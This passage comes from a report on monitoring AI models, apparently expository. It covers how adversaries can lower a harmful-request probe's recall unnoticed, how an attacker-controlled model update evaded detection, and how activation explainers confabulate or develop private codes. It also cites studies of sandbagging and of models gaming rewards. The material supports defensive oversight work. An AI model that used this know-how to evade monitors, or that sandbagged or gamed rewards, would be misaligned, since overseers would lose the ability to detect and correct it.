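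Suppose an adversary finds a way to cut the probe's recall to 10%, and everyone who sends harmful requests starts using it. The probe flags 10 harmful requests instead of 90, but it still flags 9,999 harmless ones, so the total falls from 10,089 to 10,009, or less than 1%. The number of false alarms would vary by about 100 from month to month through chance alone (the square root of 9,999), so nobody watching only the total would notice that the probe had started missing most harmful requests.

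The number of alarms that survive the second stage is more informative, since it would drop from about 186 to about 110. But Marram couldn't tell why it had dropped, because it would see the same numbers if the probe still worked and customers had sent only 11 harmful requests that month. There might also be no drop at all. If the adversary is a new customer and the other 100 harmful requests arrive as usual, the probe still catches 90 of them, and the adversary's requests pass without changing the count.

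Tracking the total number of alarms can still reveal accidental changes, because these usually also affect harmless requests, which an adversary has no reason to touch. The Mistral update that halved recall also cut false alarms by about 95%, and the one that raised the false positive rate to 15% would have overwhelmed the analysts within a day.

### What to track instead

Marram can count how many live requests the probe flags but not how many harmful ones arrive, so it has to measure recall some other way.

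A developer can start checking a probe by having testers write new harmful requests. If the probe's recall is 90%, it should flag about 18 out of 20, and if recall has collapsed to 10%, about two. Twenty requests a week are enough to reveal a collapse, but measuring a recall of 90% to within about four percentage points takes 200. The requests have to be new because the developers will already have adjusted the probe to catch the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and they consider regular human testing essential. They also found that ordinary software bugs could let attacks through, so testers should send their requests the way a customer would rather than directly to the probe.

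New requests make it hard to compare one month with the next, since recall might fall only because the latest requests were harder to detect. Marram therefore needs a second, fixed set of labelled harmful requests that is kept secret. Nobody should use it to train the probe or set the threshold, and Marram should run it after every change to the model. Harmless requests are not enough for this check. In Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled a model update reduced detection of one category of harm in three of five attempts, and neither the AUROC nor a check on stored harmless requests revealed it. Testing on 47 to 99 labelled harmful requests per category, which the attack had not used, revealed every case. Shire and Kim added this check after seeing the attack, and nobody has tried it against an attacker who knows about it. Marram should also report recall separately for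 each category, such as explosives and nerve agents, because a good average can hide a category that the probe no longer detects.

Both sets contain only attacks that Marram's own people thought of. To learn about others, Marram needs a second monitor on real traffic. This monitor should use little enough compute to run on every request, as a small text classifier would, because a random sample of the requests that passed would contain too few harmful ones. With the probe's recall at 10%, about 90 harmful requests would be hidden among 990,000, and a sample of 10,000 would contain roughly one of them.

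With two monitors, Marram can estimate the probe's recall on real attacks. Suppose analysts review the second monitor's alarms and confirm that 60 requests were harmful. If the probe also flagged 54 of them, its recall is about 90%. This estimate is too high if both monitors tend to miss the same attacks, so they should work in different ways. A text classifier is a sensible second monitor. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on attack attempts agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

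Marram should decide in advance which results would make it act. For example, if the probe's recall on the testers' requests falls below 70%, Marram might lower the probe's threshold the same day and send more requests to the language model until a new probe is ready. The requests that the second monitor caught and the probe missed would be good examples to start with when fitting the new probe.

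## Checking the tools that explain activations

A probe can flag a request, but its score doesn't show what the model was doing with that request. Marram's analysts use the NLA to investigate that. The NLA came from an outside supplier and can fail in different ways from a probe, so Marram should test it before anyone relies on its explanations.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

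Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs at Anthropic, start with three copies of the inspected model. One stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, called the verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, takes only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training has three stages:

1. The frozen model processes a large collection of text, and software records its activations at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through.
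2. The verbalizer has never had an activation as input and would write nonsense, so it needs examples to copy. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of the text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each. Descriptions that lead to a closer match earn a higher reward, so the verbalizer learns to write more like them. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from its starting style. The reconstructor keeps learning at the same time.

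If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers usually report this as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / V

V is the loss from always predicting the average activation. If V is 0.8 and L is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs typically reached an FVE of 0.3–0.4 after the second stage and 0.6–0.8 by the end.

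An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Somebody has to choose which tokens to explain, and may miss important ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's answers in a test that tempts it to commit blackmail. The model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared less often in the explanations than in the answers themselves, apparently because the sample tended to miss the short passages where the model wrote it down.

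### Why the text can be false

The description affects the loss only through the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "sugar" whenever an activation represented arsenic, and "arsenic" for sugar. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the loss would be the same as if every description were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the starting summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

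In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a waiter told to look for the man drinking champagne by the window will find him even if the glass holds sparkling water.

The starting summaries matter a good deal because they tie the descriptions to ordinary English. In a replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, researchers tested how much the summaries matter. They used Anthropic's released code and changed only the instructions Claude received for writing the summaries.

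In the first version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence, then dropped it completely within the first 100 of the third stage's about 780 steps. In the second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to remove. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, probably because descriptions have a length limit and words that don't help rebuild the activation waste space. This suggests that training removes a supplier's bias if the bias is unrelated to the activations.

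In the third version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged whether the NLA's claims were true of the text, using 1,000 new passages:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the second stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the second stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

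The NLA that began with falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, with an FVE only 0.02 lower. But 99.3% of its statements were implausible, compared with 92.4% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's statements were therefore about eleven times as likely to be plausible, a difference that the FVE scores barely reflected.

The false version may have done so well because the summaries weren't entirely false. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word seems to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of normal summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. Or the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode.

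The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup, so larger NLAs may depend less on their starting summaries. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for finer details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the NLA trained on falsehoods. A supplier could therefore honestly advertise a higher FVE for a much less truthful explainer.

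### What a reconstruction score can certify

A high FVE shows that the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activations in a form that this particular reconstructor can use, but not that any one claim in them is true.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor of a released Qwen natural language autoencoder (NLA) to compare pairs of descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from each description, and the description that gave the closer match won. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with a single claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47–73%). Altering a claim moved the rebuilt activation an average of 0.06 degrees further from the real one, while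 a light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees. The score therefore penalised rewording a description more than changing one of its claims.

The test favored the NLA by letting the judge see the real activation, which a human reader never sees. It also put the NLA at a disadvantage by treating all of its original claims as true. If some were already false, we'd expect the judge to do no better than chance on those. The sample was also small, at 35 conversations.

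Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same weakness with a different method. Changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time made the reconstruction worse in only about 2% of cases. This is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive: it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

In toy models whose contents he knew exactly, Dingeto also found private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had come to rely on. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. When he swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Full-size NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French reduced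 accuracy only slightly, and Denamganaï got a similar result for paraphrases of the Qwen NLA. The swap is still a good test for Marram to use, because it doesn't rely on the supplier's own reconstructor.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four released NLAs against the source text and found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were contradicted or unsupported. Given a passage stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA supplied three different names, all wrong. The explanations were still informative. A language model that saw only the explanation could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

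When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, confabulation increased as the FVE rose. Anthropic had found a high but roughly constant rate of confabulation, so a higher FVE didn't come with fewer false claims in either study.

These rates all concern claims about the text, because only those claims can be checked. Auditors mostly want to know what the model intends or suspects, and nobody has measured how often an NLA is right about that. It might be more accurate about intentions than about names and dates, but the fact that it invents names is a reason not to assume so.

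### Activation oracles and their confidence

An activation oracle answers questions about the inspected model's activations. For instance, an analyst can give it activations and ask whether the model represents the request as dangerous. The oracle is usually a copy of the inspected model, fine-tuned on many activations paired with the desired answers.

Questioning an activation oracle is convenient when the analyst knows what to ask, but the question also gives the oracle something to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their oracles' false answers harder to recognise than an NLA's for this reason, and rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists two other problems. Some answers are too vague to check. Others are correct only because the oracle has worked out the nearby text from the activations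 and answered from that text, which a person with the transcript could have done without the oracle. Improved training made the answers more specific, but the oracles still frequently invented details.

The training data also affects which faults an oracle can find. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the data but kept the training recipe. The oracle's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for reward hacking but fell on all four other tests, including from 0.83 to 0.76 for sycophancy. A supplier's average score would not show these differences, so Marram should ask for results on each fault it cares about.

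An oracle's answer comes with no indication of how likely it is to be right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of estimating this likelihood. They used twenty copies of a model, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without writing it, so a correct answer had to come from the activations. They tested four oracles and collected 6,000 answers for each combination of oracle and method. The table gives the range across the four oracles. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right.

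| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high", out of five labels | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
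| Scoring each of 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The written number is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong.

Scoring a list of candidate words worked best. The software computes the probability the oracle assigns to each word and picks the most probable, instead of letting the oracle write freely. This stops generic words such as "secret" or "password" from displacing the right answer. The method found the right word in a third to a half of the cases where the free answer named none of the candidates. But it always chooses from the list, so if the right answer isn't there, the analyst gets a wrong one. Marram could use it to ask which of ten hazardous compounds a request is about, but not to discover a hidden goal that nobody had thought of. For that case, Torrielli and colleagues suggest sorting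 free answers by agreement or probability and checking the top ones by hand.

### Blind spots after fine-tuning

Since Marram fine-tunes its model, it might expect the best oracle to be one trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of different copies. Where the models gave hints and had seen only the secret-word game in fine-tuning, the oracles named the hidden word this often:

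| Oracle trained on | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model had become worse at naming "leaf" in particular. A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle had learned not to output it. Undoing the fine-tuning in some of the oracle's middle layers partly restored the answer. The effect persisted when a model hid two words at once. The "leaf" oracle named "moon" more readily than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

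One plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a word that is present throughout training but is never the right answer to a question. A planted fault might be just as constant. The study covers five words and one small model, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, so we can't tell how general the problem is. But with little effort, Marram can keep an oracle trained on the original model and compare its answers with those of any newer oracle.

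### Corroborating an explanation

The simplest check is to repeat the question. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 194, about 183 of them correct, and discard about 283 other correct answers. It is useful to an analyst looking for a few reliable leads, but poorly suited to an audit that concludes a model is safe because nothing turned up.

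NLA users can make a similar check across tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But this check mainly filters out random errors, because an explainer with a blind spot, or one trained on slanted summaries, could make the same mistake every time.

A causal test goes further by changing something and watching what the model does. With an NLA, it works like this:

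1. The analyst edits the explanation, changing only the claim in question.
2. The reconstructor builds one activation from the original text and another from the edited text. Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction, Δ.
3. Software adds Δ to the model's real activation, scaled to a chosen strength α: h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.
4. The analyst checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts, and compares the result with that of a random direction.

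Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet for which the NLA indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, and the model began to end the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and may have done so partly by promoting the word "mouse" directly. A second test avoids that objection. Opus had been answering with even numbers, against the user's request, because its instructions rewarded them. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction.

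A successful edit is good evidence for the specific claim the analyst edited, but not for the rest of the explanation. If the edit fails, that is only weak evidence against the claim, because the model may use that information at another layer.

An analyst can often change the prompt instead of using an explainer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a model that misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed two of the code's parameters, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with access to an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The cause and the behaviour often both appeared in the NLA's text, but the link between them appeared for only 0.6%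 of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is a serious result for anyone who wants explainers to give reasons. Explainers are still useful because they have helped auditors find faults planted in models, and a prompt edit can only test a cause someone already suspects. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading explanations for themes and seeking independent evidence before fully trusting a finding. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. This faulty data was much better evidence than the explanations, but the researchers might not have looked for it without them.

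### Training better explainers and more readable models

These checks work around an explainer's errors. Two newer methods try to reduce them in training.

Lek and colleagues noticed that ordinary reconstruction gives no credit for some true and useful statements. If every activation has length 1, the lowest average loss that a description allows is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Imagine that an activation can point right, left, up or down, each equally likely. With no description, the four directions average to zero and the loss is 2. A description that correctly narrows it down to "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right still average to zero, so the loss is still 2.

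Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter and earns a reward. They compared the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support:

| Inspected model | Ordinary NLA training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
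| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as informative as before. This is progress, but most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that richer feedback doesn't guarantee truth. They also relied on an AI judge throughout.

Dingeto changes the inspected model instead of the explainer. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to one layer while the model trains. Each predictor has to read some designated content from the activation, such as whether a particular word occurred recently, and the model's loss includes the predictors' errors:

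total loss = text-prediction loss + w × predictors' loss

The model therefore learns to keep that content where a linear probe can find it. Marram could designate the names of hazardous reagents, then use a newly fitted probe to check any explanation that mentions one. Unlike the probe training described earlier, which pushed a harm score down, RECAP rewards the model for representing a known fact accurately, so it creates no obvious pressure to hide anything from the probe.

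On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, fresh probes read 64 designated words with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without RECAP. The model's text prediction hardly got worse with 64 words, though the decline was clearly larger with 512. An adversary who could edit the explanations removed about 87% of the penalty that the reconstruction score puts on a false word, but a probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on an ordinary model. The adversary couldn't alter the activations that the probe read in either model, but this protection only helped when the model had learned to keep the content readable.

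The RECAP model did better than the ordinary one only on the designated words. Readability also faded within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless the predictors stayed in place, so Marram would have to include them every time it updated the model. Even if a probe can read a fact, that fact may not influence what the model does. RECAP is promising for a short list of important facts, but nobody has tried it on a large model.

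### An acceptance test for an outside explainer

Before testing, Marram should ask the supplier which model version, layer and text the NLA was trained on, and who wrote the starting summaries and with what instructions. The layer can determine what an NLA reveals. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an NLA trained just before the middle of a model picked up a planted motive that NLAs trained at a later layer missed.

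Marram then runs its own tests, on material the supplier has never seen:

1. **Check the checkable claims.** Marram runs the NLA on 200 passages, half of them from laboratory work. An AI judge splits each explanation into claims and compares them with the passage, quoting its evidence, and a person rechecks 100 of the verdicts. Marram records the error rates for themes, names and details separately.
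2. **Swap similar passages.** A second judge answers questions about a passage from the explanation alone, then tries again with the explanation of a near-identical passage in which the answer differs, such as one where Bob lent Alice the book instead of the reverse. If its answers are equally good both times, the explanations contain only the general topic.
3. **Alter one claim.** Marram takes 100 explanations, each with a claim that a person has confirmed, and makes that claim false. The reconstructor should prefer the true version. A score of 90 out of 100 would put the real rate between about 83% and 94%.
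4. **Replace the reconstructor.** Marram trains a second one without using the supplier's explanations. If true claims still help it but the overall score drops sharply, the supplier's pair may be using a private code.
5. **Hide something known.** Marram fine-tunes several copies of its model to keep a secret word, and a few to keep none. It counts how often the explainer reveals the word and how often it produces a secret that doesn't exist.
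6. **Compare with the transcript.** A language model that sees only the transcript answers the same questions. Marram has no reason to pay for an explainer that can't beat it on anything.

Marram should set the pass marks beforehand and let the results determine how it uses the tool:

| Result | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| Adds nothing to the transcript, or can't tell similar passages apart | None |
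| Adds something, but often gets names and details wrong | Choosing where to look |
| Themes are reliable and the known secrets turn up | Reporting recurring themes, with independent evidence |
| Also prefers true claims to altered ones, with either reconstructor | Quoting single claims, with the measured error rate |

On present evidence, the released Qwen NLA would get no further than the second row. Marram's analysts could use it to choose which conversations to examine, but couldn't quote it to the managers as evidence. They would also need to repeat the tests after each round of fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to carry over well from one fine-tuned version of a model to another, but did not study this carefully.

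## Helping human readers resist misleading explanations

Even if an explainer passes all of these tests, the inspection can still fail because of how a person reads its output. One of Marram's analysts may believe a sentence because it is well written, or skim it because the release is due tomorrow. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only with epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. These are the four conditions in Ditz and colleagues' list of assets.

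### The four conditions at an analyst's desk

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. An analyst lacks it if the NLA reports that the assistant "suspects a test" and the analyst can't tell whether that is true. Selective reading also reduces it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have seen a system's verdict tend to notice whatever agrees with it. A probe's flag is such a verdict, so an analyst who opens a case because of the flag may read the evidence selectively.

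In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In some of these models, the most active sparse autoencoder features included some labeled as programming errors, hedging and refusal. The paper calls this weak evidence at most, and the researchers disagreed about whether the features would have helped the auditors. But the same labels could easily have looked like proof to someone who already suspected the model.

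Causal power is the ability to change what happens. Marram's analysts have it if they can delay a release or take the assistant offline. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An analyst has only a pseudo-option if nobody reads their warnings until after the release.

Exhaustion and threats undermine self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. An analyst with 240 alarms to read in a day will probably give the last one little thought. A good explainer can make this worse, because people who rely on a dependable system gradually stop checking it.

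An analyst with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else affected. An analyst whose bonus depends on the release date may not want to find a problem. Holding analysts accountable for their decisions can help, but Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may stop overruling it. Marram should therefore ask analysts for a written reason whether they clear an alert or raise one.

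Some of these failures are deliberate. In Ditz and colleagues' analysis, coercion undermines an overseer's self-control, and bribery undermines their fitting intentions. They recommend using simulated attacks and role-play to train staff to recognise impersonation and phishing, and giving staff a procedure for reporting threats and a secure channel for whistleblowing. They also recommend anti-bribery training and compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work may encourage good intentions, but that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests.

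### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested epistemic access by showing people an AI's answers, with or without explanations, and counting how often they accept wrong ones. They call accepting a wrong answer overreliance.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the largest of these experiments, with 1,626 people. Participants judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so following it blindly was not the best strategy. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. When they also saw an explanation, they scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book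 reviews, explanations made them about 5% more accurate in those cases, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people skip checking an AI's answer when checking takes as much effort as the task. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in small and medium ones. Giving the same path as a list of moves ("left, up, right") did not help. When the drawn path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. Paying a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent per correct maze also reduced overreliance.

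An NLA's sentences are more like the list of moves than the drawn path. They are worse than the list in one respect, because the list always matched the path the AI had proposed, while an NLA may confabulate.

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for, and explanations may not reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant mark in the pictures. Among people who had no warning about such marks, the median rating for these faulty classifiers was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had the warning, only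 one kind of explanation lowered the median to 2. That kind measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance, so it is little help against a fault nobody suspects.

Experiments with language models have produced similar results. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, preregistered a study of 320 people who predicted strangers' incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o. Written explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but neutrally worded ones made people follow the AI more often, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations, full of exaggeration, had less effect. Plain, sober prose therefore doesn't protect readers, and most inspection findings are written that way. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that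 more than 200 people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave five groups of 25 school-leavers science and mathematics questions that most couldn't solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were right.

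| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues favour giving arguments on both sides. This is sensible, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. They also describe the full reasoning as persuasive but not informative. That doesn't fit the table well, because the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones.

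Participants were poor judges of what had helped them. They most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model wrote that argument after the AI had answered. Marram therefore can't rely on whether the analysts like its explanations to find out if the explanations work.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer LSAT questions. People who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its prediction. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5%. The explanations probably helped because readers could check the arguments against the questions themselves. Marram's analysts have no such text for checking a claim about an activation, so they need another source of evidence.

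### A procedure for reading explanations

Marram could have its analysts work through explanations in five steps. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on explanations of model internals, and the evidence for each step comes mostly from studies of people judging an AI's answers.

Before opening the NLA's output, the analyst reads the transcript and writes down what the model seems to be doing. Sterz and colleagues suggest this order because it keeps the system's output from shaping the person's judgment. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists deciding first and delaying the AI's advice among the remedies that researchers have tried. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which making people think harder reduced their reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice. This could matter more for advice about a model's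 internals, since an explainer is most valuable when the transcript looks innocent. An analyst who has just written "nothing wrong here" may be slow to take it back, so Marram should treat the first note as a point of comparison rather than a position to defend.

Next, the analyst sees the explanation beside the evidence for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce overreliance: getting people to consider the evidence themselves, and helping them understand how reliable the AI is. Marram can do both on one screen by showing the passage, the explanations of neighbouring tokens, the NLA's measured error rate for that type of claim, and the best argument against the claim. The analyst won't be able to check any of this as easily as a path drawn on a maze, and the nearest equivalent is a causal test of the claim.

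Marram also mixes in explanations known to be false, mainly to measure how well readers tell true claims from false ones. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's errors in training also become better at spotting them later. Suppose an analyst reads 20 explanations with a confirmed claim and 20 in which someone has altered that claim to make it false, and accepts 18 of the first group and 6 of the second. Both numbers are needed because an analyst who rejected everything would catch every false claim but also reject every true one.

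These are respectable scores, but Lek and colleagues found that at least 76% of the claims from the NLAs they checked were contradicted or unsupported. If 80 of every 100 claims are false, this analyst accepts 18 true ones and 24 false ones, so more than half of the claims the analyst accepts are false. With only twenty false examples, the analyst's actual rate of accepting false claims could also be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, so Marram would need to keep testing over several months. The false claims used for testing should resemble the NLA's own mistakes, and someone must remove them before the findings go into a report.

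A second analyst then reads the same cases without seeing the first one's conclusions. If the two are equally skilled and make unrelated mistakes, both will accept about 16 of the 20 true claims and 7 of the 80 false ones. The share of accepted claims that are false then falls from 57% to 31%. If the same fluent sentences mislead them both, that share doesn't fall. Marram can make their mistakes less alike by giving them different explainers, and can use the known-false claims to measure how often they make the same mistakes. When the analysts disagree on a claim, Marram should settle it with a causal test rather than drop it, because dropping disputed claims would discard about four of the 20 true ones, and one of those might be an important warning.

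Analysts should not report to anyone who gains from the result, so someone outside the release team should assign their cases and set their pay. The maze study suggests rewarding analysts for accuracy on the known cases instead of for the number of alerts they clear. A bonus worked for a few mazes, but it may not work as well for months of difficult reading.

### AI systems as readers

A few people can't read everything an explainer produces. Language models increasingly write and grade the labels for sparse autoencoder features, with little human checking. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends which features a person should examine first in a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. The system compares several independently written explanations of each feature and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. This is a good use of limited human attention,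 though explanations can also agree because they share a mistake.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for faults in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The agents raised the average success rate of the auditors' attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the auditors often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes, and the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what the auditors tried afterwards. Giving the auditors the formal right to make the final decision did not ensure that they made it themselves. Marram can let an AI system search widely, but its analysts should write their own verdicts before they see the AI's.

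An AI reader can also work with little human help. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs just by querying the medical models. But the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds to look for. The language model gave the same verdict in all three runs on each medical model, so the result rests on 24 flawed models rather than 72 independent tests. Marram therefore can't treat repeated runs of one AI system as separate readers. The paper recommends having a program check each of the AI's proposals on the inspected model before a person reads it, which would suit Marram well.

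An AI reader may also share errors with the model it is inspecting. If Marram used a copy of its own assistant as the reader, any backdoor in the assistant would be in the reader too. A different model from the same developer might have learned from much of the same data and have the same gaps. The reader might also share weaknesses with the explainer. For example, a Claude model might be too easily convinced by explanations from Anthropic's NLAs, which learned their style from Claude. Nobody has measured how large these effects are for explanations of internals. An AI reader also gives an adversary another target, as Ditz and colleagues warn about AI-assisted oversight in general. The transcripts it reads may contain text meant to influence it.

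Marram should therefore choose an AI reader from another developer and test it on the same known-false explanations it gives its analysts. If the AI reader accepts the same false claims as the analysts, it adds speed but little protection. Tests on planted faults are also useful, but Karvonen and colleagues caution that success on these may not carry over to naturally occurring ones.

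## Keeping records and reports trustworthy

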